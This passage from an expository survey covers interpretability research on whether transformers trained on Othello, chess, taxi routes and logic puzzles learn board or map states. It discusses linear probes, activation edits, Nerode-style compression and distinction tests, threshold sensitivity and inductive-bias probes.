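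Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, now known as OthelloGPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move is one of 60 symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start. The symbols carry no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

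On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network after removing all games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent. They note that some of the test boards could still have appeared in its training data, because different move orders can lead to the same board.

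They then trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent on the network trained on random games and 9.4 per cent on the one trained on championship games, but their error stayed above 25 per cent on the untrained network. The untrained network is needed as a control because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

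A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the activations to test whether changing the encoded board changed the network's predictions. In each test case, they chose one square and changed its content, for example from white to black. They adjusted the activation vector at the last move by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new content. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers also use activations that still reflect the old board. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted wrong and missing moves.

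By this count, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors and the edited one averaged 0.12. In a further 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the average still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the answers for impossible positions, so it must compute its predictions from something very like a board.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the choice of labels had caused this result. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

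The labels matter so much because converting "mine" or "yours" into black or white takes a nonlinear step. If one number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, their product gives the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of the two numbers always has the same sign as their product, so a nonlinear probe can recover the colour from a network that stores them separately, but a linear probe can't.

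The linear directions also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which left 0.10 errors per case. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per case.

A probe's high score may partly reflect how easy the squares are to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well one can predict the board from the moves without working out any flips. This baseline uses only whether a square has been played, by whom and how long ago, and simpler facts such as the move number.

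| Labels | Probe | Accuracy in Nanda and colleagues | Accuracy in Garg | Baseline without flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% | 74.5% | 80% |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.7% | 89.2% | 80% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% | 98.6% | 81% |

The linear probes for colour do worse than the baseline, so their accuracy is not evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probes for "mine" and "yours" close 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg's nonlinear probes are less accurate than the earlier ones, probably because they had far less training data. A baseline that approximated flips would score higher, but it would have to approximate them very well to explain an accuracy of 98.6 per cent.

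### Chess and other networks

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the method to chess, using a network trained to predict the next character in records of real games. Linear probes again recovered the board state, and editing the activations changed the network's internal representation of it. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues report in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) that their chess network makes legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time.

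Chess probes need a baseline too, because many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of a game. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a suitable control from the same study of chess networks. Probes find little information about the board at the first layer, but an unsupervised method for finding features still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction there when the score included pieces on their starting squares. The best score at any layer was 0.85.

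The chess network also estimates how skilled the players are. Karvonen extracted a direction for skill, and adding it to the activations raised the network's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. If two move orders lead to the same position but one contains a beginner's blunder, the next moves have different probabilities, so a minimal network for predicting human games should represent the two histories differently. Random Othello games are a better test of minimality because their moves don't depend on player skill.

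In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Bart and LLaMA-2. When trained on all the random games, every model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's final vectors to another's, instead of probing each square, and measured how similar the vectors became. For GPT-2 and Bart on random games, the cosine similarity was 93.1 per cent. They consider such scores stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probe results. But these models had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage 26.8 per cent of GPT-2's moves and 31.7 per cent of Bart's were illegal, so such high similarity evidently doesn't require a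 correct board. The compared vectors also come from the same step of the same game, so they share the last move and the move number as well as the board.

Two papers from 2026 support the linear probes more directly. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained some networks on a single variant of Othello's rules and others on a mixture of variants. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked for every variant, though less well in the networks trained on mixtures. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg designed probes that treat the square and the disc's owner as separate concepts, whereas ordinary probes learn unrelated directions for each square.

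### Many local rules

Probes show that the network represents the board, but not how it computes that representation. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that the network has no general procedure for updating the board. Their best guess is that it combines many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is usually but not always right.

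For example, one rule in the network's earliest layers applies when A4 is played and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards one owner. The rule applies regardless of who owns B4 and C4, so it sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers then have to correct. In many games, the probes' readings for a square moved back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up conflicting rules.

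Lin and colleagues found similar rules for choosing moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs along a line make a move legal. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons each indicated whether any pattern from a particular group was present, with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. In layers 4 to 6, counting from zero, neurons tied to a single move covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns.

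Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 per cent on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. The small effect suggests that several neurons support the same move. Switching off pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the matching move by 15 per cent, so these neurons make legal moves less probable. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps the network spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, as training on random games requires.

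Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps in guessing which moves are legal, since corner moves are rarely legal early in the game. A later study, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron.

Readers of Lin and colleagues' post raised two good objections. One was based on a comparison between the network and a circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of parallel steps. Each part of such a circuit makes a simple local check, so the circuit can look like a set of unrelated rules even though it implements an exact algorithm. On this view, the important question is whether all the rules follow from one short description.

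The other objection is that the local rules may be close to the best that this architecture allows. The network has 8 layers for up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time, and any solution must work with partly computed boards. Transformers face the same limit on long automaton tasks. Lin and colleagues do not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

The depth objection is convincing, but neither position settles whether the network is minimal, because local rules could in principle produce exactly the same vector for every move order that leads to a board, and a compact algorithm could produce vectors that still depend on the order. But local rules make some failures more likely. The network would represent the wrong board if no rule handled a rare combination of discs. Different move orders also trigger different rules, whose side effects on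 the vector may not cancel completely.

### The minimal automaton for legal play

When the task is to decide whether a list of moves is legal, the board and the player to move determine every legal continuation, so histories that agree on both are equivalent. For example, the sequences C5 E6 F3 E3 F4 and C5 E6 F4 E3 F3 lead to the same board with white to move.

Different boards can also be equivalent. All finished games belong to the same Nerode class because none of them can continue. The shortest random game in Yuan and Søgaard's statistics has 9 moves and the longest games have 60, but they all end in the same minimal state, regardless of who won. Nothing in OthelloGPT's training rewarded merging these boards, because its vocabulary has no end-of-game symbol and its input is at most 59 moves long.

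Boards with one empty square are a better test. If either player can fill the square, that move is the only legal continuation, regardless of whose turn it is, because the records leave out passes. These boards therefore fall into at most 60 classes, one for each square that can be empty, while the 63 discs have 2⁶³ (about 10¹⁹) possible colourings.

Some discs' colours stop affecting which moves are legal earlier than this. A move can flip a disc, or use it to trap others, only along the disc's row, column or diagonals. Once all of these lines are full, the disc's colour no longer has any effect. With one empty square left, this is true of between 38 and 42 of the 63 discs, depending on where the square is. A network that still encodes their colours stores more information than the minimal automaton needs.

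The published probe scores can't show whether OthelloGPT drops these colours, because they are averages over whole games. If the network lost the colours of all 40 or so irrelevant discs after move 59, a probe would have to guess them and would get about 20 wrong. Averaged over 59 positions of 64 squares, this would add only about half a percentage point to the error, which is about the total error of Nanda and colleagues' best probes. A probe trained only on irrelevant discs late in the game could show whether the colours are lost, but nobody appears to have tried this.

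Nanda and colleagues found that the probes become less accurate towards the end of the game. They also compared the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network has the right legal moves. From about move 30, the network sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when the probes had to read only 90 per cent of the board correctly, or only the squares that make each move legal.

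They suggest that the network may not compute the full board when simpler rules are enough, or that it may have difficulty computing it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. Its moves should not get worse if it is only discarding colours it no longer needs, so at least part of the decline looks like a failure to compute the board. The network also still uses its board late in the game, since editing it after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

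Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white merges few histories in practice, so it is only a small step towards the minimal automaton. A minimal machine need not record which player is black, because swapping all the colours and the player to move leaves the legal moves the same. But two histories can merge this way only if their boards have the same number of discs and different players to move. Each move adds one disc, so both histories have the same number of moves, and the player to move can differ only if someone has passed.

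Passes may lead OthelloGPT to conflate some game states. Garg found that the model's top prediction was legal in 99.94 per cent of positions overall but in 98.67 per cent of those after a pass. A network would make this kind of mistake if it computed whose turn it was only from whether the number of moves was odd or even.

### Different routes to one board

A transformer's last vector need not contain the minimal state, unlike the hidden state of a correct recurrent network. Finding almost the whole board in that vector therefore shows something that the model's correctness alone would not, namely that histories leading to different boards usually have different vectors.

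Linear probes can classify every square correctly even if each history has its own vector, including histories that lead to the same board. The probes for all 64 squares depend on at most 128 directions, two per square, and OthelloGPT's residual stream has 512 dimensions. Two vectors could agree in all of these directions and still differ in the other 384. They could also differ within the 128, because a probe is correct whenever the right label scores highest. Editing the activations to change the board doesn't show whether histories with the same board share a vector either, because each edit is made within one history and does not compare two such histories.

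No study appears to have measured how far apart the vectors are when different move orders lead to the same Othello board, but there is evidence that the vectors contain information about the move order. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to read which discs the last move had flipped, and it reached an F1 score of 0.97. The board alone doesn't determine which discs were flipped. If two move orders lead to the same board but end with different flips, and the probe is right about both, their vectors must differ.

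Some of this is unavoidable, because the last move is the network's input at that position. The two five-move histories above end with F4 and F3, so they are different vectors in the first layer. But the network also uses the information about flips. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction for a flipped disc, the predictions moved towards those for a board where the disc had not flipped, and the errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. Information that is redundant once the network has computed the board may still help compute it.

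Li and colleagues found another possible sign that the network's representation of a board depends on the moves that led to it. Probes of moderate size classified a square's state most accurately when the square had been in that state for some time, but not too long. In the two histories above, the boards match but the discs on F3 and F4 have different ages, so the network may represent those discs more clearly in one history than in the other. But disc age also varies with the stage of the game, so this result is only suggestive.

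The network also seems to distinguish between histories that contain different kinds of illegal move, though these all share one dead state in the minimal automaton. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that told apart moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs and moves that only the opponent could have made. But the network never saw an illegal game in training, so training did not push it to merge these cases.

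In chess, the same position can arise after different numbers of moves, so one can compare histories of different lengths. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) used linear probes to edit a chess network's representation of the board and succeeded in 88 per cent of cases, judged by the probability of legal moves. They conclude that the residual stream depends on the current board rather than on how the game reached it, so one can apply the same edits at different times.

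This would be evidence of merging, but the edits only require the directions for the board to be the same at different times, and the rest of the vector can still depend on the route. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found that the strength of an edit should fall exponentially as the input gets longer. The length of the game therefore seems to affect at least the scale on which the network encodes the board. A chess board also isn't a complete state, since the right to castle depends on whether the king or rook has moved.

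The network's behaviour can also depend on the route to a board. Vafa and colleagues found, in tests described in the next section, that an OthelloGPT trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in Leela, a strong chess program whose network receives the last eight boards instead of a list of moves. Changing the earlier boards usually made little difference to the network's output but sometimes made a large one, which Jenner and colleagues could not explain. They then fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without the earlier boards, and it played as well as before.

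## Tests that compare a model's continuations from different histories

Nerode equivalence suggests a test that needs only a network's outputs, whereas a probe needs access to its activations. The test gives the network two histories and compares the continuations it allows after each. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two measurements and applied them to models of taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles. Several models that almost always predicted a legal next step failed to treat equivalent histories alike.

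Tests of this kind cannot detect harmless redundancy, like that of the four-state parity machine. They can detect only conflation and duplicate states that lead to different outputs.

### The boundary between two states

In these tasks, a history is a list of moves, and the verdict is whether all the moves were legal. The *boundary* from state q₁ to state q₂ is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at the last move.

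In cumulative Connect-4, for example, suppose two boards differ only in column 1, which has room for two more disks on the first board and one on the second. The continuations (1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 2, 1) are legal only on the first board, and they belong to the boundary because only their last move separates the boards. The continuation (1, 1, 5) is not in the boundary because its second move already separates them. The boundary in the other direction is empty because every continuation that is legal on the second board is also legal on the first.

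A boundary can include long continuations. For one pair of boards, Vafa and colleagues find that the shortest continuation in the boundary has 4 moves and the longest has 30. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves don't separate the boards.

To compare a network's boundaries with the true ones, one has to decide which continuations the network allows. A trained network gives every symbol some probability above zero, so Vafa and colleagues set a threshold ε, usually 0.01. The network *accepts* a continuation if it gives each symbol in turn a probability above ε. If the history s₁ leads to q₁ and s₂ leads to q₂, two scores follow:

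- *Boundary recall* is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂.
- *Boundary precision* starts from the network's own boundary, the shortest continuations it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. It is the share of these that really are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which accepts exactly the legal next moves after every history has recovered the automaton. Getting next moves nearly right guarantees much less. For example, consider a Connect-4 model that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of one seventh. With 1,000 rows, each column can have 1,001 different heights, so no column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷ of the states, or about 99.3 per cent, and in those states every move the model makes is legal. But the model accepts every continuation after every history, so it never accepts a continuation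 after s₁ that it rejects after s₂, and its boundary recall is zero.

### Compression and distinction

The *compression test* compares two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined, and precision is 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The *distinction test* compares histories that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall. Neither test is enough alone. For example, the Connect-4 model that ignores the board passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike.

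Nobody can check every continuation, so Vafa and colleagues use samples. To test compression, they take two histories that lead to the same state and draw 30 complete continuations from the network after one of them, using only symbols to which the network assigns a probability above ε. They then check whether the network also accepts these continuations after the other history. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. More samples can only lower the score, so the published figures are upper bounds. To test distinction on the street map, they approximate the true boundary with continuations of up to five moves.

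### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting intersection and a destination, then a list of compass directions such as N or SW, then a symbol for the end of the ride. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because the end symbol is legal only at the destination.

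Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route. *Shortest paths* join the endpoints of real taxi rides. *Noisy shortest paths* join the same endpoints after street lengths are randomly changed to imitate traffic. *Random walks* consist of random turns, and the final intersection is treated as the destination.

| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
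|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages are rounded, and no model was perfect. The first two models did badly on both tests, even though the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of endpoints. The random-walk model distinguished states almost perfectly but failed to compress half of them. Its failures appear only in longer continuations, and its compression precision is 100 per cent when the test compares just the next turn.

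Random walks visit far more combinations of intersection, route and destination than shortest paths do, which may explain the improvement. But the comparison doesn't control for training data or model size. The random-walk model was trained on 4.7 billion symbols, against 1.7 billion for noisy shortest paths and 120 million for shortest paths, and it had 1.5 billion parameters, against 89 million for the shortest-path model. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the noisy-path model also had 1.5 billion parameters and fourteen times the data of the shortest-path model, and it did no better.

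The low compression and distinction scores also mean different things, because the tests are based on *legal* turns and the networks learned to predict *likely* ones. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. Most of the true boundary consists of such turns, so its distinction recall would be low even if it represented every intersection correctly. But it would pass the compression test, since the shortest route from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. The shortest-path model's compression score of 0.10 therefore reflects a real fault, while its low distinction scores are partly an effect of the training data.

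With noisy shortest paths, even the compression score is doubtful. Vafa and colleagues used only 50 sets of street lengths, so the turns a taxi has already taken can indicate which set applies. A perfect predictor could therefore correctly assign different probabilities to continuations after two routes to the same intersection. With random walks, by contrast, the probabilities of the next turn depend only on the intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far, and the two histories in each test pair have the same number of turns. A perfect predictor would therefore score 1, and the random-walk model's score of 0.50 is the clearest evidence in the experiment that training did not merge equivalent histories.

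### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes imply. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds real streets as long as a route follows them. When a route makes an illegal turn, the algorithm adds a made-up street in that direction to a nearby intersection. It picks the intersection from which the route can continue legally for longest. In the map drawn from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes, some streets labelled north-west run east and others need flyovers.

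Random errors in a few directions might produce a similar map, so the researchers also changed directions at random in correct routes, until as many routes contained errors as in the model's output. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. The model's errors therefore aren't isolated random substitutions, but the model could still have the right map and lose its place, which would also produce a run of related errors.

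In the detour test, the experimenters replace some of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51 per cent of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

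### Othello and logic puzzles

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from the original OthelloGPT study.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games gave the best results in the paper, and it stayed almost perfect under detours. The championship network failed for nearly every pair of openings that lead to the same board. As with noisy taxi routes, some of these failures may reflect sound prediction, because a strong player avoids many legal moves and the opening may carry information about who is playing. But when the experimenters replaced 10 per cent of the championship network's moves with random legal ones, only 5 per cent of its games were valid.

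The logic puzzles extend the tests to large language models. Three people sit in three seats, and a history is a list of statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seatings that the statements allow. Since the experimenters couldn't obtain probabilities from every model, they asked each one whether a further statement was possible, and let it reason in writing before answering. A model should give the same answers after any two lists that allow the same seatings.

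GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the highest compression precision, 0.53, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 40 per cent. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.35.

These figures can't distinguish a failure to merge histories from ordinary reasoning mistakes. In the compression test, the model judges the same five further statements after each of two lists, and the pair fails if its answers differ on any of the five. A model that judged each statement independently with 84 per cent accuracy would pass only 21 per cent of pairs, the same as GPT-4, even though it had no tendency to treat particular histories differently.

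All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same tests on the leading language models of 2026. The closest application to ordinary language is *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), which treats the user's intention as the state and tests whether differently worded prompts with the same intention get the same response. Recent work has mostly used the original tests to compare training objectives on the Manhattan map, as *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) does.

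### How much depends on the threshold

The compression score is strict because a single disagreement makes a pair of histories fail. Suppose the 30 sampled continuations have 30 turns each, or 900 turns in total. If each turn independently had a 1 in 1,300 chance of falling below the threshold after the second history, half of all pairs would fail. Real errors probably cluster, so this isn't an estimate for the random-walk model, but it shows that a score of 0.50 is compatible with rare disagreements.

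A turn can also fail because its probability is 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds in a smaller run, with these results for the random-walk model:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
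| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold the model accepts many illegal turns, so it rarely distinguishes two histories, whether or not they are equivalent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the models coherent, which is correct if coherence means a perfect score on every measure. But at 0.0001 the random-walk model compresses 79 per cent of states and loses almost nothing on distinction, considerably better than the headline figure. No threshold gives comparable results for the model trained on shortest paths. At 0.0001 its compression precision is 0.36 and its distinction recall is 0.29.

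Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the threshold is ad hoc and replace it with a simpler criterion. They call a model *sound* if the move it ranks highest is legal after every legal history. To look for counterexamples in chess, they let an adversary play White against the model. The adversary chooses the legal move after which the model gives the most probability to an illegal reply.

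None of the study's 24 chess models was sound. A model trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-symbol prediction eventually made an illegal move in 97 per cent of attacks. Detours like those of Vafa and colleagues, which play the move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, succeeded in only 52 per cent, less often than random moves. Vafa and colleagues' detour test may therefore understate how easily a model fails.

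The chess results also complicate the case for random training data. Only about 39 per cent of attacks succeeded against a model trained on 16 million human games, so it looked much sounder than the one trained on random games. When Balogh and Jelasity began the games with 60 random moves instead of familiar openings, the success rate rose to 86 per cent. They suggest that a model trained on human play favours a few good moves and returns to familiar positions, where its faults don't show.

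Soundness is a weaker requirement than correct states, however, because a model can conflate two boards and still pick a move that is legal on both. The adversary needs no threshold because it doesn't compare histories. It can prove that a model makes errors, but its failure to find one is little evidence about whether the model's states are minimal. One finding does concern equivalent histories. Many models became unreliable as soon as a game exceeded 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, although the rules for moving the pieces don't depend on the length of the game.

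### A correct map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) make the most detailed criticism of the Manhattan experiment in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the random-walk model's activations and argue that it has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position.

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the model's activation vectors from the moments when rides were at that intersection. On new rides, the nearest average identified the current intersection 99.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. They also edited the activations to change the taxi's represented location to a different intersection beside its destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct final turn in more than half of the trials, so it uses these activation directions to choose turns.

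Errors arise because the directions for 4,516 intersections overlap in a small part of the activation space. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the directions for other intersections interfere, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at one of those instead. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of rides like those used to reconstruct the map, where the endpoints are typically 32 turns apart instead of 9. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changes the test pairs for a similar reason, so that failures of long-range planning don't count as faults in the map. However, Vafa and colleagues had already drawn maps from more typical pairs of endpoints, and those maps also contained impossible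 streets.

The compression test gives the strongest evidence for this criticism. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test, and could read the correct shared intersection after both histories in every pair. They then kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away to make the continuations longer. Compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the intersection was still readable after both histories in 99.8 per cent of cases. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the model has mistaken one intersection for another at the end of the history.

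The difference in probabilities still shows that the model hasn't fully merged the two histories. Both continuations contain the same turns and lead to the same destination, so if the histories had left exactly the same information, the model would give the same probabilities after both, errors included. Some information about the route must therefore remain and affect later predictions. Decoding the same intersection from both states isn't evidence against this, because two different vectors can have the same nearest average. The random-walk model thus seems to have redundant states that are harmful only over long distances.

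Strengthening the correct intersection's direction after every turn raised compression precision from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports the view that a weak position signal causes many of the failures, but leaves a good part of them unexplained. The defence also does not extend to the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17 per cent in the noisy-path model, compared with 99.6 per cent in the random-walk model.

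### Fine-tuning on new tasks

A correct network that uses two states for one situation passes the compression test, but its redundancy may show when it learns something new. Suppose we fine-tune the four-state parity machine to give a new label to the history 1, which ends in the state *odd, last symbol 1*. The equivalent history 10 ends in a different state, so it may not get the new label.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle called an *inductive bias probe*. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a pretrained network on 100 histories with their labels, and collect its predictions for other histories. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they calculate two scores. One measures how consistent the predictions are across histories with the same state, and the other measures how well the predictions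 separate histories with different states. Both scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

The test was applied to ten-move Othello openings that were all permutations of the same moves, so a network couldn't succeed by noticing which moves had occurred. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703 for same boards and 0.624 for different boards. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.708 and 0.843. By this measure, learning to play legal moves didn't help the transformer treat equivalent histories alike, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing different boards.

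The result is consistent with a network that has redundant states. In the earlier tests, a transformer trained on random Othello games had a compression precision of 0.98, so its outputs were nearly the same after equivalent histories. Yet the transformer here often gave such histories different labels. However, these are different networks, and fine-tuning changes the weights, so the scores also depend on how the network learns from 100 examples. Two vectors may be close enough to give the same legal moves but still fall on different sides of the boundary between the new labels.

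Recurrent architectures did better than the transformer on a simpler task, in which a walker moves along a row of five positions. An LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921, while the transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677.

It is less clear how well the scores predict performance on useful tasks. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores learned new functions of the Othello board more accurately, such as which colour has more discs. But among the five pretrained networks in their tables, the simple recurrent network separates boards best and has the lowest accuracy on all three new functions. The pretrained transformer reached 96 per cent accuracy on the disc count, against 75 per cent for the untrained one, despite its worse scores. Pretraining had evidently given it information about the board that it could use when fine-tuned on a larger dataset.

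### Planets and the choice of state

The same paper applies the method to simulated planetary orbits, where the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A transformer predicted future positions almost perfectly. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, the formula that best described its predictions was wrong, and different for each of five samples of solar systems. They also gave 10 of the 450 forces in an orbit to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, though this test covered only five solar systems and didn't involve fine-tuning.

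*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure largely to the experimental set-up. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on slightly noisy coordinates, given as ordinary numbers. Transformers with a long context predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions. Those given only the most recent positions represented the forces instead.

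When time steps are short, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one, so a transformer with a short context has little to use besides the compact state. A long context permits an equally accurate method that uses the whole history. The reply therefore mostly qualifies the original result, by showing that it depends on how much of the past a transformer can access.

### Grouping by legal moves

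Vafa and colleagues suspected that the Othello networks group boards by their legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its output often had some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. To test the idea more generally, they split pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones, and scored each group separately.

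| Pretrained network | All different boards | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network separated boards less well if they had the same legal moves, so the networks do group boards by legal moves. The grouping is only partial, since the scores in the middle column are well above zero. It also explains very little of the networks' overall difficulty in separating boards. Few pairs have the same legal moves, so leaving them out hardly changes the score, and the transformer scores only 0.625 on pairs whose legal moves differ.

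Grouping states by their legal next moves is coarser than Nerode equivalence because it considers only continuations of one move. For example, the walker on five positions can't move left at position 1 or right at position 5, but at positions 2, 3 and 4 it can move left, move right or stay put. Grouping by legal moves therefore gives three classes. But two moves to the left are legal from position 3 and illegal from position 2, so those positions are not equivalent, and the minimal automaton has a separate state for each of the five positions.

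The three classes couldn't serve as the states of a correct machine, because the middle class doesn't determine whether a move to the left takes the walker to the end of the row or leaves it in the middle. A network that always predicts legal moves must still distinguish between positions within the middle class somewhere. The fine-tuning test detects that the network generalises new labels partly according to the three coarser classes.

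Beckmann and colleagues found the same pattern inside the random-walk taxi model, which represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar vectors. For 91 per cent of intersections, the vector was closer to the average for its own set of legal turns than to the average for any other. They argue that this makes the model more robust, because if it confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn will usually still be legal.

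They also followed a smaller taxi model through training. Its vectors indicated the legal turns before they reliably identified individual intersections, which suggests that the model first groups intersections by their legal turns and then separates them within each group. The standard minimisation procedure also splits coarse groups into finer ones, but it would stop before separating routes that lead to the same intersection, as the taxi model went on to do.

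## Networks trained on random processes

The tests in the previous section used a threshold to turn a network's probabilities into accept-or-reject decisions, and the scores depended on the choice of threshold. For a random process, one can define equivalence from the probabilities themselves. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation has the same probability after both. The resulting classes, called *causal states*, are the probabilistic counterpart of Nerode classes.

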